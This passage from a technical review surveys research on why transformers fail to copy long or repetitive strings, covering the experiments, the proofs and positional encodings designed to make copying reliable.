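Prompting cannot show whether a model fails because of its pretraining or because of a limit of its architecture. Veitsman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on each task separately. It uses learned APE, the encoding covered by the theory. Each task had 45,000 to 100,000 training examples with lengths up to 100, and the test lengths were 101 to 200. In the retrieval tests, the query appeared only in the first half of the string, which forced the model to look far back. For copying, the lengths include both source and copy, so the longest source strings in training had about 50 symbols.

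The model reached zero training loss on all ten tasks. On the longer test strings, it kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks that have a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on the other four. The gap between left and right largely disappeared.

Fine-tuning reversed two of the prompting results. Prompted models had done badly at retrieval from the first occurrence, but the fine-tuned model did it perfectly at twice the training length. Repeated forward copying was nearly perfect under prompting, but after fine-tuning it broke down on longer strings. Accuracy on short prompts is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can learn a rule that generalises to longer strings.

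Untrained position vectors cannot explain the four failures, because GPT-2 had used all of these positions in pretraining and Veitsman and colleagues applied random offsets during fine-tuning. The experiment's main weakness is that it covers only one model, which is old and uses a positional encoding now rare in large models. The averages also include only runs whose training loss reached zero.

### Switching off induction and anti-induction

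If pretraining favours one direction, this could be because phrases in ordinary text are often repeated in the same order and hardly ever in reverse. Pretrained models would then have strong induction heads and weak anti-induction heads. Veitsman and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, but they tested the heads using unique copy in both directions.

They first measured each head's attention, during copying, to the matching source token (anti-induction) and to the token after it (induction). Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

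They then disabled each circuit by path patching, which replaces selected activations inside a model with activations saved from another run. In the first run, they stopped every source position from reading the token before it, so that no position received a label, and saved the resulting keys and values. In the second run, they inserted the saved vectors only where the targeted circuit needed the label. They replaced the keys for induction heads, which use the label to find the right position, and the values for anti-induction heads, which find the position by its token and then read the label.

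Disabling the induction circuit ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction circuit did the reverse. This held in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy fell to zero when the circuit needed for the task was disabled and did not change when the other circuit was disabled.

The result applies to short strings without repeats, since the test strings used only lowercase letters. How the models copy strings with repeats remains open.

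### The same tasks with RoPE

The formal guarantees cover learned APE and NoPE, while Llama and Qwen both use RoPE. To check whether this difference matters, Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on all ten tasks, with APE and with RoPE. They reused Huang and colleagues' length bins and search over 54 configurations, and averaged three successful runs for each task.

With APE, the results matched the predictions on every task. With RoPE, they matched on the six retrieval tasks, but models trained directly on unique copy did not generalise perfectly to longer strings in either direction. Veitsman and colleagues instead produced correct copies by repeatedly applying a model trained on retrieval, with each answer fed back in as the next query, and by changing the markers so that starting and stopping also became ordinary lookups.

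So a RoPE transformer can copy long unique strings, but training on copying does not reliably produce one that does. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the cause is a real difference between the encodings or an optimisation problem. Likewise, none of the RoPE models that Cai and colleagues trained copied longer strings well until they had been trained on retrieval. The published summary, that RoPE agrees with the theory, is accurate about what the architecture can do but overstates what training on copying achieves.

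### A sharp limit after fine-tuning on 50 tokens

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained models to copy random strings of at most 50 tokens. They stopped training each model when it copied every string of length 50 exactly or after 10,000 steps. They then tested longer strings that still fitted in the model's context.

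Exact-match accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed from model to model, then collapsed. The fall is too abrupt for a constant error rate per token, so the error rate must rise beyond some length.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the collapse to a limit on how many different outputs a transformer can produce at all. The argument starts from finite precision. A prompt of m vectors with d numbers each can take only so many distinguishable values. If every number lies between −r and r and the model cannot tell apart values closer than ε, there are at most

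(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable prompts. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one output, so this is also a limit on the number of outputs. But a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of length n. Once n exceeds

m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V,

there are more sequences than prompts, and some sequences cannot be the output of any prompt of that length. Beyond this threshold, the reachable share shrinks by a factor of V with every extra token. Sampling does not help much, because a sequence that greedy decoding cannot reach never has a probability above 50%.

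For Pythia-160M, a small open model, d = 768, r is about 64, ε = 1/1024 and V = 50,304. Each number can take about 130,000 distinguishable values, and the threshold is roughly 835 output tokens per prompt vector.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues used cramming, in which they froze the model and adjusted one to five prompt vectors by gradient descent until the model produced a chosen text word for word. As predicted, success stayed high up to some length and then fell quickly, and that length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. For Pythia-160M, it was about 90 tokens per vector on passages from books, a ninth of the theoretical limit. Across seven models, the simplest version of the bound was 8 to 20 times too high and a refined version 5 to 11 times, which is close for a bound that uses so little information about the model.

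The bound does not explain the copying result, though. In a copying task the prompt contains the whole string, so it grows with the output, and the limit of 835 output tokens per prompt vector is never reached. Each string to be copied also has its own prompt, so there are always enough prompts.

Meyer and colleagues rely instead on a second theorem, which limits the number of outputs for prompts of any length. It needs the stronger assumption that a model cannot distinguish two prompts whose overall mixes of vectors are similar enough. An alternative version assumes that the model cannot detect the deletion or duplication of a small enough fraction of the tokens. For copying, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a model that cannot detect one missing token in a long string cannot copy that string exactly. Guo and colleagues prove a similar insensitivity rather than assuming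 it, but only for certain encodings and for long runs of one repeated token.

The second theorem also gives a threshold far too high to explain the collapse. For Pythia-160M, it guarantees unreachable sequences only at lengths above 10^3,900 tokens. The true limit could be lower, and Meyer and colleagues leave an empirical test of the theorem to later work. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, proved that a transformer can retain only a limited amount of information from a prompt, however long the prompt is.

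A simpler explanation is that the models learned a copying procedure adapted to strings of up to 50 tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on strings of up to 100 or 200 tokens would help to test this. If the collapse then moved to a greater length, the training range would be responsible, whereas a fixed capacity would leave the collapse at the same length.

### Whether a longer training range is enough

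If the training range is what matters, large models might avoid the problem because their range is very large, a possibility Veitsman and colleagues raise themselves. They do not know which lengths are new to Llama or Qwen, and they leave open whether length generalisation matters at all for a model trained on very long contexts.

This is consistent with the theory, because a deployed model only has to work up to its context limit. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently large limit, a two-layer transformer exists that copies every string up to that limit, including strings with repeats, and that its width can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the limit.

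A model with a long context may still have had little training on long copies, because pretraining text probably contains few exact copies of long, repetitive strings. A model that matches recent tokens can also lose its place in a short string if a long enough stretch repeats. The Lorem Ipsum errors occurred at about 500 tokens, far inside the models' context limits. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports that newer commercial models also miscopy strings well within their context limits, and that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two-symbol strings did not eliminate the errors.

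The objection is largely right for ordinary prose, as the perfect copies of research papers suggest. It is much weaker for DNA sequences, long keys and other text without meaning, where errors are hard to spot and can do damage. For these, Veitsman and colleagues suggest letting the model call a program to copy the text instead of generating it token by token.

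## Frontier models and repetitive strings (2026)

The largest commercial models copy ordinary text well, but they still miscopy repetitive strings, even ones far shorter than the models' context limits. Two groups found this in 2026 using specially built strings, though their methods differed in almost every detail.

### Two-symbol strings and periodic data

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports a Tsinghua University team's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Two of the tests use strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. The team divided this range into five length bins, each about twice as wide as the one before, and drew 50 strings per bin.

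One test uses nested strings. The generator starts with a random symbol, then repeatedly writes the string so far, a new random symbol, and the string so far again. Three rounds can produce this:

`0` → `0 1 0` → `0 1 0 1 0 1 0` → `0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0`

In the last string, the block `0 1 0` occurs four times at regular intervals, followed by `1`, `0`, `1` and the end of the string. A model that looks up its last three symbols therefore finds conflicting continuations. Longer strings have the same problem at every scale. A nested string of 4,095 symbols is one string of 2,047 symbols written twice with one symbol in between. When a model has copied the first half, its last 2,047 symbols match the source in two places, one followed by the middle symbol and the other by the end of the string.

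In the other test, 95% of the symbols are `a` and the rest are `b`, in random order. Runs of `a` average 20 symbols, and a string of 4,000 symbols typically contains about one run of 100 or more.

Every model miscopied a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell as they got longer, often to well below 50%.

The third test, which resembles a practical task, gives the model 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, to rewrite as a Python list. The readings imitate nine kinds of signal, such as a pendulum or a pulse train, and each signal repeats exactly every 2 to 10 readings, so a list of 500 can contain the same ten numbers 50 times. The models often failed here too, but the failure rates probably overstate the risk for measured data, because noise from real sensors would make most stretches of the list unique. The task also largely tests whether the model stops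 at the right point, since a model can follow the cycle correctly and still write too many or too few numbers.

Longer strings also contain more repetition, so these tests do not separate the effects of length and repetition. To separate them, the Tsinghua team ran another test at a fixed length of 1,000 symbols. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters to fill the string, then flipped each letter from `a` to `b` or back with a fixed probability. With blocks of four letters, about 92% of the blocks stay unchanged at a flip probability of 2%, and about 32% at 25%. The team ran 50 strings for each setting on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

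All three models copied less accurately as more blocks survived, at every block length. This is the strongest evidence that repetition itself causes errors, because the string length, the alphabet and the prompt stay the same. It does not show which errors the models make, because exact-match accuracy counts any error as a failure. At a flip probability of 2%, a string has about 20 exceptions to its pattern, and a model could fail by writing the regular pattern in place of one of them or by writing the wrong number of blocks.

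### A mixture of two ways to copy

The Tsinghua team conjecture that language models combine copying by position with matching the last few symbols. Copying by position would fail at unfamiliar lengths, and matching would fail on repeated text, which fits both patterns in the results.

The team could not inspect the commercial models, so they examined attention in a small RoPE transformer trained on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with two heads in its first layer and one in its second. On a 100-symbol string that the model miscopied, the first layer attended to the special tokens around the boundary between source and copy, which the model could use to track its position in the string. It also attended to tokens at a fixed distance back, which the team interpreted as local matching. The second-layer head attended to the correct source position but also, at regular intervals, to wrong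 positions close to it. On longer strings, the attention to the boundary tokens broke up once the copy passed the training length.

This is reasonable evidence for a mixture in the small model, but weaker evidence for one in GPT-5.5 or Gemini, which have many more layers and trained on ordinary text. The commercial models' decline with length could also occur without a positional procedure, since a model that only matches recent symbols meets more ambiguity in longer strings. The team also did not disable the heads separately, as Veitsman and colleagues did with induction circuits, to find out which ones the model depends on.

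### Random letters, long runs and a single letter

Guo and colleagues used lowercase letters instead of two symbols and varied the amount of repetition more widely. They tested strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 characters under three conditions:

- **Random:** each letter is drawn independently from the alphabet.
- **Moderately repeated:** the string consists of runs of one letter, with an average length of 101.
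- **All identical:** the whole string is one letter.

The experiment included 50 trials for each length and condition on six model variants. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning and with medium reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with low and medium thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 ran with thinking disabled.

The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but accuracy could fall sharply on the other two kinds. Their errors included stopping early, writing far too much and returning nothing. Asked to copy 300 `b`s, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters. The experiment capped each answer at 20,000 tokens. If the model's tokeniser encodes four `b`s as one token, as some tokenisers do, the answer had 19,996 tokens, so the model probably kept writing until it reached the cap. On another string of 300 identical letters, it stopped too early.

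Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty answers, 43 on moderately repeated strings and 69 on all-identical ones. That is about 22% of its 500 trials with repetition, compared with none of its 250 trials on random strings. An empty answer is a different fault from a miscount and could come from the software that serves the model.

Similar failures had appeared in earlier models. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text, and linked the problem to attention sinks, models' tendency to give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. Chroma's *Context Rot*, which covers 18 older models, includes a task with repeated words and reports that performance became less reliable as inputs grew.

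### Why stopping is the hard part

When a model copies a string of identical letters, it is unlikely to write a wrong letter. The difficulty is stopping after the right number, which requires comparing how many letters it has written with how many are in the source.

An induction head gives almost no help. Suppose the source has 300 `b`s and each is one token. The head looks up what followed earlier `b`s, which was another `b` in every case except the last one in the source. The formula from Huang and colleagues then gives these probabilities:

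| Letters copied so far | Correct next token | Probability of the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `b` | 1/300 |
| 299 | `b` | 1/598 |
| 300 | end marker | 1/599 |

The end marker is less likely where the model should stop than at the start of the copy. Matching more tokens does not help until the match reaches back to the start of the copy. Under greedy decoding, a model that relies on this lookup would never stop.

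Models can also fail to stop copying in text that hardly repeats. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to copy clauses, passages and code out of longer documents. A common error was to copy past the end of the requested passage. The team measured how far the logit of the next source token exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This margin was usually large inside a passage, but in the overruns it was small at the point where the copy should have ended, so a slightly stronger signal to stop would have prevented the error.

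### The saturation proof

Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers cannot both copy a long run of one letter and stop at the right place. The proof covers models whose only positional information is a distance-dependent penalty on attention scores that becomes constant beyond some distance. It assumes that the computer uses p-bit numbers and adds the terms inside the softmax from left to right, rounding after every addition.

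If a program keeps adding the same positive number to a total stored in p bits, the total stops changing after at most 2^p additions, because it never falls and p bits can represent at most 2^p different values. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in model training, repeatedly adding 1 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 256. The next sum, 257, has no exact representation and rounds back to 256, so the total stays there.

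Now consider an input that ends in a long run of `b`s. The model has no position vectors, so every `b` enters the first layer as the same vector. A head at the last `b` adds up contributions from three stretches of the input, in this order:

1. The text before the run and the first few `b`s, whose contributions do not depend on the length of the run.
2. The middle of the run, where every token has the same vector and the same penalty and so contributes the same amount.
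3. The last few `b`s, which always stand at the same short distances from the head's position.

Adding one more `b` lengthens only the middle stretch. If that stretch already has 2^p tokens, the total has stopped changing before the head reaches the last few `b`s. Those `b`s then add the same amounts to the same total, so the head's output is exactly the same as before.

All `b`s far enough into the run therefore leave the first layer with the same vector, and the argument repeats in the next layer. Each layer adds 2^p tokens to the required length of the run, plus the distance n at which its own penalties become constant. In a model with D layers, the next-token prediction stops depending on the length of the run after

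κ = (n₁ + 2^p) + (n₂ + 2^p) + … + (n_D + 2^p) tokens.

To copy L `b`s, a model must write another `b` after L − 1 of them and the end marker after L. If L − 1 is at least κ, it makes the same prediction at both points, so it either makes a mistake before it finishes the copy or writes all L letters and continues until the context runs out. Making the vectors wider does not help, because the argument does not depend on their width.

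The theorem covers three encodings:

- **NoPE** has no penalty at all, so n is zero in every layer.
- **Recursive ALiBi** computes the penalty for each distance by adding the slope to the previous penalty and rounding. This sum also stops changing after at most 2^p steps.
- **Bounded Hard-ALiBi** qualifies if its windows are at most 2^p tokens long, because every position beyond a window has zero weight.

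For these encodings, copying must fail on some long strings if D × 2^p grows more slowly than N, the length of the longest string the model should handle.

The proof does not cover ALiBi when the program multiplies the slope by the distance directly, because the penalty then keeps growing with distance. It does not cover RoPE either, which most large language models use. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, small models using ALiBi or RoPE also failed on long runs of one letter at lengths within the training range, so the kind of rounding in the proof is not the only possible cause.

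The guaranteed threshold is also much higher than the lengths at which commercial models fail. A two-layer NoPE model that does all its arithmetic in 16 bits has a threshold of 131,072 tokens. Actual sums can stall much sooner, at 256 in the bfloat16 example, but a 32-bit total of ones stalls only at about 16.8 million. Programs can add numbers in a different order, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of summing.

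With exact arithmetic, the length of the run still affects the prediction through the share of attention that goes to the tokens before it, but this effect shrinks as the run grows. Guo and colleagues cite a related result by Barbero and others, which shows that for a fixed model with a suitable positional encoding, the change in the final vector from one more repeat eventually becomes arbitrarily small. With finite precision, rounding then removes this change.

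### Whether the models lose the count

If saturation causes the failures, the model's internal representations should lack the length of a run, just as its answers do. Studies of counting, a closely related task, suggest that the explanation is more complicated.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters how often a word occurs in a list. A linear formula applied to the models' internal vectors recovered the right count almost perfectly at every layer, even when the answer was wrong. A feed-forward block late in the network overrode the count with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling that block changed the answer, which confirms that it contributes to the error.

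Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, extended this to longer sequences and newer models. They gave 205 models a sequence of identical items separated by a delimiter and asked how many items it contained. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317, so models newer than those in the two copying evaluations still miscount long sequences.

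They also asked two models to copy the sequence instead of counting it. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items, more than they could count. Beyond that, they made the same kinds of errors as in counting, where answers were often off by a constant amount or were round numbers. A model that can copy more items than it can count does not need an explicit total to stop at the right place, but its procedure still has a limit.

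Dai and Fan looked for the count in the layers of six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, when it exceeded the models' counting capacity. In all six, an estimate from the early layers still rose with the true count, although much more slowly than below that capacity. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose. This fits a combination of the two explanations, in which the signal weakens as the sequence grows and the later layers fail to use what remains of it.

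### Tokens, prompts and scoring

The two copying evaluations differ in ways that could affect the scores.

| | *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | two symbols, or numbers | 26 letters |
| Longest string | 4,095 symbols, or 500 numbers | 3,000 characters |
| Tokens | one per symbol in the binary tests | whatever the tokeniser produces |
| Reasoning | low for Gemini, off for DeepSeek and Qwen | two settings each for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, off for DeepSeek and Qwen |
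| Scored answer | digits, letters or numbers in the output | the line of letters closest in length to the target |

Tokenisation can change the task of copying a string of identical letters. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits 300 `b`s into 75 copies of the token `bbbb`, and 302 `b`s into the same 75 tokens followed by `bb`. The model then has to count 75 tokens instead of 300 letters, but if it stops one `bbbb` token early, its copy is four letters short. It can also write the same letters with different tokens, such as `bb` twice instead of `bbbb`, so that the copy no longer lines up with the source token by token. Two models with different tokenisers therefore face different tests at the same character length.

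The Tsinghua team avoided this by adapting the symbols to each tokeniser. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek received nested strings made of `000` and `111`, while Gemini and Qwen received `0` and `1`, so every symbol was one token. In the test with 95% `a`s, all five models received the same space-separated letters. The models still failed, so merged tokens are not the whole explanation. Venkatesh also found that tokenisation explained none of the counting failures in smaller models.

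The format of a string still affects how far a model can count. Dai and Fan found that one model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, the choice of model explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of counting capacity, while the format explained only 6%.

The prompts also differed. The Tsinghua team put the string on a new line after a request to copy it, while Guo and colleagues put it between a dollar sign and a full stop, followed by a colon. Neither group measured how much the wording affects the results, although it had a considerable effect in the retrieval tasks of Veitsman and colleagues.

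Guo and colleagues' extraction rule is mostly lenient. It removes quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases, and if a model gives several answers, it picks the one whose length is closest to the correct length. A model that tries several lengths could get credit for one lucky attempt. But the rule scores only one line, so a correct answer spread over several lines counts as wrong. Models score almost perfectly on random strings under the same rule, so the rule probably causes few of the failures.

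With 50 trials per setting, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a fall from almost perfect copying to frequent failure is much larger than sampling error would explain.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Reasoning could in principle help, since a model could count the letters before writing them, but in a run of identical letters, a note such as "200 so far" does not identify which place in the source it refers to.

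## Positional encodings designed for copying (2026)

To copy a string reliably, a transformer has to match each position in the copy to its counterpart in the source, and none of the standard positional encodings makes this easy. In 2026, two groups designed encodings with this correspondence built in. Other researchers have kept the encoding unchanged and run the same layers more times on longer strings.

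### Standard encodings on 2,000-letter strings

Guo and colleagues first measured how well transformers with the standard encodings copy when the training data contain a lot of repetition. They trained models with six layers, eight heads and a width of 512 on strings of 1 to 2,000 lowercase letters. A tenth of the strings were random, a tenth consisted of one repeated letter, and the rest consisted of runs of repeated letters whose average length varied from string to string.

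The table shows the mean and standard deviation of exact-match accuracy over three seeds, on strings of 1,993 letters. In the moderately repeated strings, runs average 101 letters. The last row shows the model Guo and colleagues designed, which has only two layers and a width of 256. They tested it at 1,992 letters.

| Encoding | Random letters | Moderately repeated | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
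| NoPE | 0.750 ± 0.244 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.049 ± 0.084 |
| RoPE | 0.972 ± 0.030 | 0.809 ± 0.071 | 0.257 ± 0.367 |
| ALiBi | 0.997 ± 0.006 | 0.927 ± 0.038 | 0.122 ± 0.080 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.215 ± 0.129 | 0.056 ± 0.006 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.969 ± 0.021 | 0.007 ± 0.006 | 0.028 ± 0.039 |
| Value–output rotation | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

These lengths all occurred in training, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failures. On random letters, matching the last few letters is enough, and every encoding except NoPE scores above 0.96. Hard-ALiBi, which suits n-gram matching, gets a perfect score there but drops to 0.215 on moderately repeated strings. On strings of a single letter, where the only realistic error is stopping at the wrong point, no standard encoding averages more than 0.26.

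RoPE scored 0.257 ± 0.367 on single-letter strings, averaged over three runs that differed widely. Three scores between 0 and 1 can have that mean and standard deviation only if one run copied about two thirds of the strings and the other two copied less than a tenth each. A single run could therefore have suggested that RoPE copies most of these strings or very few.

Each standard encoding ran in one configuration, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and training wound down once the loss stopped improving. A wider search could therefore change the ranking of the five, but they would have to improve a great deal to match a much smaller model that made no errors in any run.

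### Writing distance into the copied vector

A head that attends to a run of identical letters collects the same vector whichever letter it attends to, because RoPE and ALiBi affect only the attention weights. Value–output rotation, which the researcher Jianlin Su described in 2025, puts positional information into the vector itself. The head rotates each value backwards by an angle proportional to its own position, takes the weighted sum, and rotates the result forwards by an angle proportional to the current position:

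output(t) = R^t Σ w(t, j) R^(−j) v(j)

Here R turns a pair of coordinates by 1/q of a full circle, where q is the head's period. If the head puts all its weight on a marker at position m, the output is R^(t−m) v(m), the marker's value turned by t − m steps. After q steps the vector is back where it started, so the angle gives the remainder when the distance to the marker is divided by q.

In the construction by Guo and colleagues, the first layer measures the distance from the marker that opens the source and from the marker that cues the copy. After k copied letters, the model is k places past the copy marker, and the token it needs is k + 1 places past the opening marker. The second layer turns the query forward by one step and attends to the source position with the matching remainders. When the copy is complete, the same lookup finds the end-of-input marker, so the model stops. The lookup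 does not depend on which letters are being copied.

A single head can tell apart only q distances, so the trained models use four heads with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Distance from the marker | Remainder mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 11 | Mod 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 18 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,942 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5,022 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The four periods are different primes whose product is 5,005, so by the Chinese remainder theorem each distance from 0 to 5,004 has a different combination of remainders. Beyond that the combinations repeat, so a distance of 5,022 (17 + 5,005) has the same combination as a distance of 17.

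Some distances nearly collide much earlier. Distances 17 and 1,942 have the same remainders except the last, which differs by one. If the second layer adds up the cosines of the angle differences, an exact match scores 4 and this near miss scores about 3.89. The construction scales the scores up enough that even this small gap puts all the attention on the right position.

Adding periods quickly increases the number of distances the heads can distinguish. Eight heads whose periods are the first eight primes, 2 to 19, would distinguish 9,699,690 distances, so the two-layer transformer in the existence proof needs little extra width to copy longer strings.

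### The collapse at 5,005

Guo and colleagues trained the value–output models on the same mixture of strings and tested them at every eighth length up to 10,000. All three runs copied perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000. From 2,008 to 5,000, mean accuracy was 0.980 on random strings, 0.996 on moderately repeated ones and 0.998 on strings of one letter. Accuracy dipped at a few of these lengths, and one run copied only 44% of random strings at its worst length.

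At 5,008 letters, the next length after 5,000, accuracy fell to 0.0035 on random strings and 0.25 on moderately repeated ones. At greater lengths it was near zero on both.

The number 5,005 comes only from the periods, not from the training strings, which stopped at 2,000 letters. Matching recent letters gets no harder between 5,000 and 5,008, and attention that weakened with length would cause a gradual decline. But a model that finds its place by remainders should fail just past 5,005, because the remainders repeat after that. In a string of 5,008 letters, the 1st and 5,006th letters have the same remainders, as do the 2nd and 5,007th and the 3rd and 5,008th. The 4th letter has the same remainders as the end-of-input marker.

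Results on strings of one repeated letter show that the remainders do not fully explain the models' behaviour. At 5,008 letters, the three runs copied 73%, 91% and 3% of these strings. Confusing two letters does no harm when all letters are the same, but a model that relied only on the remainders should still fail to stop correctly, because the remainders are the same after 3 letters, when it should continue, and after 5,008, when it should stop. The models in two of the runs must therefore have used some other information to decide when to stop. Guo and colleagues claim only that the models have probably learned to use the rotations. Training with periods 5, 7, 11 and 17 would be a good further test, since the collapse should then move to 6,545.

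To test whether the rotation has to act on values, Guo and colleagues ran a control with the same two layers, four periods and training data, but rotated queries and keys instead, as RoPE does. Although these models trained for longer, none copied any 2,000-letter test string exactly. On random strings they got about 5% of the letters right, barely above chance. On strings of one repeated letter they got every letter right but never predicted the end marker in the right place.

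The control shows that these four periods do not work on queries and keys in a network this small. It does not show that copying requires rotated values, because the six-layer RoPE model copied 97% of random strings. Guo and colleagues leave open whether queries and keys could work at the same depth and precision.

### Repeating the same layers

Value–output rotation has a maximum length that the designer fixes by choosing the periods. Looped transformers avoid a fixed limit by letting the amount of computation grow with the string. As described earlier, Fan and colleagues run the same block of layers n times on a string of n symbols, and each pass moves the string one place to the right. For `0 1 1`, the input is

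`0 1 1 > # # #`

where `>` ends the source and `#` is the end marker. After three shifts the string stands in the answer area, and the model reads off all its symbols at once instead of generating them one by one.

Training compares the output with the correct answer only after the last pass, without supervising the intermediate shifts. But the number of passes varies with string length, so the same block has to finish a string of 7 symbols in 7 passes and one of 8 symbols in 8. The simplest way to do both is to make one unit of progress per pass.

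For copying, the block had two layers and no positional encoding. Fan and colleagues trained it on binary strings of fewer than 20 symbols and specified the number of passes to run. It still copied almost perfectly when strings were ten symbols longer than the training maximum, while an ordinary 40-layer transformer failed. Running a fixed 20 passes also helped ordinary next-token prediction, but less.

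Fan and colleagues also tried a rule that works without being given the number of passes at test time. It runs many passes and keeps the model's most confident output. This worked almost as well for copying, because the output stabilised once the string was in place. The method takes a lot of compute, though, since a string of 1,000 symbols needs 1,000 passes over the whole sequence.

A larger study found that success depends heavily on the random seed. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped models on strings of fewer than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60, with 18 seeds for copying. They compared four ways of setting the number of passes in training, including learned stopping, which trains a small extra layer to determine when to stop.

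In the table, "best pass" accuracy counts a string as correct if any pass from 1 to n + 2 produced the right output. The next column gives accuracy under each method's own stopping rule, which a practical system would have to rely on.

| Passes in training | Best pass | Own stopping rule | Spread across seeds (best pass) | Longest length with at least 90% (best pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% | 27.7 points | 25 |
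| n | 68.7% | 43.8% | 13.2 points | 35 |
| n, varied at random by up to 5 | 55.9% | 54.4% | 8.5 points | 30 |
| learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 2.7 points | 25 |

Models trained with exactly n passes were the most likely to reach the right answer, but they often stopped at the wrong pass. Varying the number of passes made the stopping point matter much less. Learned stopping was the most consistent across seeds but the least accurate at its best pass. It did best on the study's three other tasks (binary addition, bracket matching and listing the distinct symbols in a string).

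Copying may be the exception because it has a natural solution with one shift per pass. If a 15-symbol string sometimes must be ready after 10 passes, single shifts are too slow, and training pushes the model towards another procedure. Kuo and colleagues do not test this explanation. They conclude more generally that a stable procedure can still be the wrong one. None of the four methods maintained a mean accuracy of 90% up to twice the training length, even with the best pass chosen for them.

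### Text as rows and columns

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* takes a different approach. In an ordinary sequence, the symbol to copy lies a distance back that depends on the length of the string. If the source and the copy stand on separate lines, the same symbol is always one line up, in nearly the same column:

| | Col. 0 | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
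| Row 0 | Input | : | a | b | a | a | line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | a | b | a | a | end |

To write the `b` in row 1, the model starts from column 2 and must copy the token one row up and one column to the right. The same offset gives every other symbol. At the end of the copy it points to the line break, which can serve as a stop signal. Repeated letters create no ambiguity because the offset does not depend on them.

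The Tsinghua team's encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number, which increases after each line break, and a column number, which counts from the start of the line. Half of each query and key rotates with the row and the other half with the column. Attention scores can then depend directly on the differences in row and column. Vision models already use similar encodings for the vertical and horizontal positions of image patches.

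The team prove that no one-layer transformer whose encoding depends only on relative distance can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. This covers RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. One layer with 2D-RoPE can copy binary strings up to a length that grows as a power of the size of the weights. Two layers with ordinary RoPE can also copy by position in principle, so when such models fail in practice, the cause must be at least partly that training doesn't find this solution.

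This does not contradict the proof by Huang and colleagues that copying arbitrary strings lies outside the class guaranteed to generalise. The positional relations in their proof depend only on the distance between two positions, whereas 2D-RoPE takes its coordinates from the line breaks in the text.

The team trained models from scratch on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with eight seeds per configuration. The ratio of the two symbols varied across strings from even to 95:5. When trained only on evenly mixed strings, models with standard encodings copied those perfectly but did poorly on uneven ones, as a model that matches recent symbols would. After training on uneven strings, models with standard encodings copied every kind of test string within the training lengths, but all of them failed on longer ones.

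With 2D-RoPE, a one-layer model copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length, and a twelve-layer model at up to 100 times. This difference does not show that depth hurts, because the twelve-layer models had a context of only 26,000 tokens, compared with 260,000 for the one-layer models. A context of 26,000 tokens is enough to copy a string of at most about 13,000 symbols, which is too short to test copying at 1,000 times the training length.

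The team also prove that any one-layer 2D-RoPE model that minimises the training loss under a loose enough limit on its weights will copy strings far longer than those in training. The proof assumes randomly chosen rotation speeds, while the experiments use the standard fixed ones. It also covers only weights that minimise the loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

### When there are no line breaks

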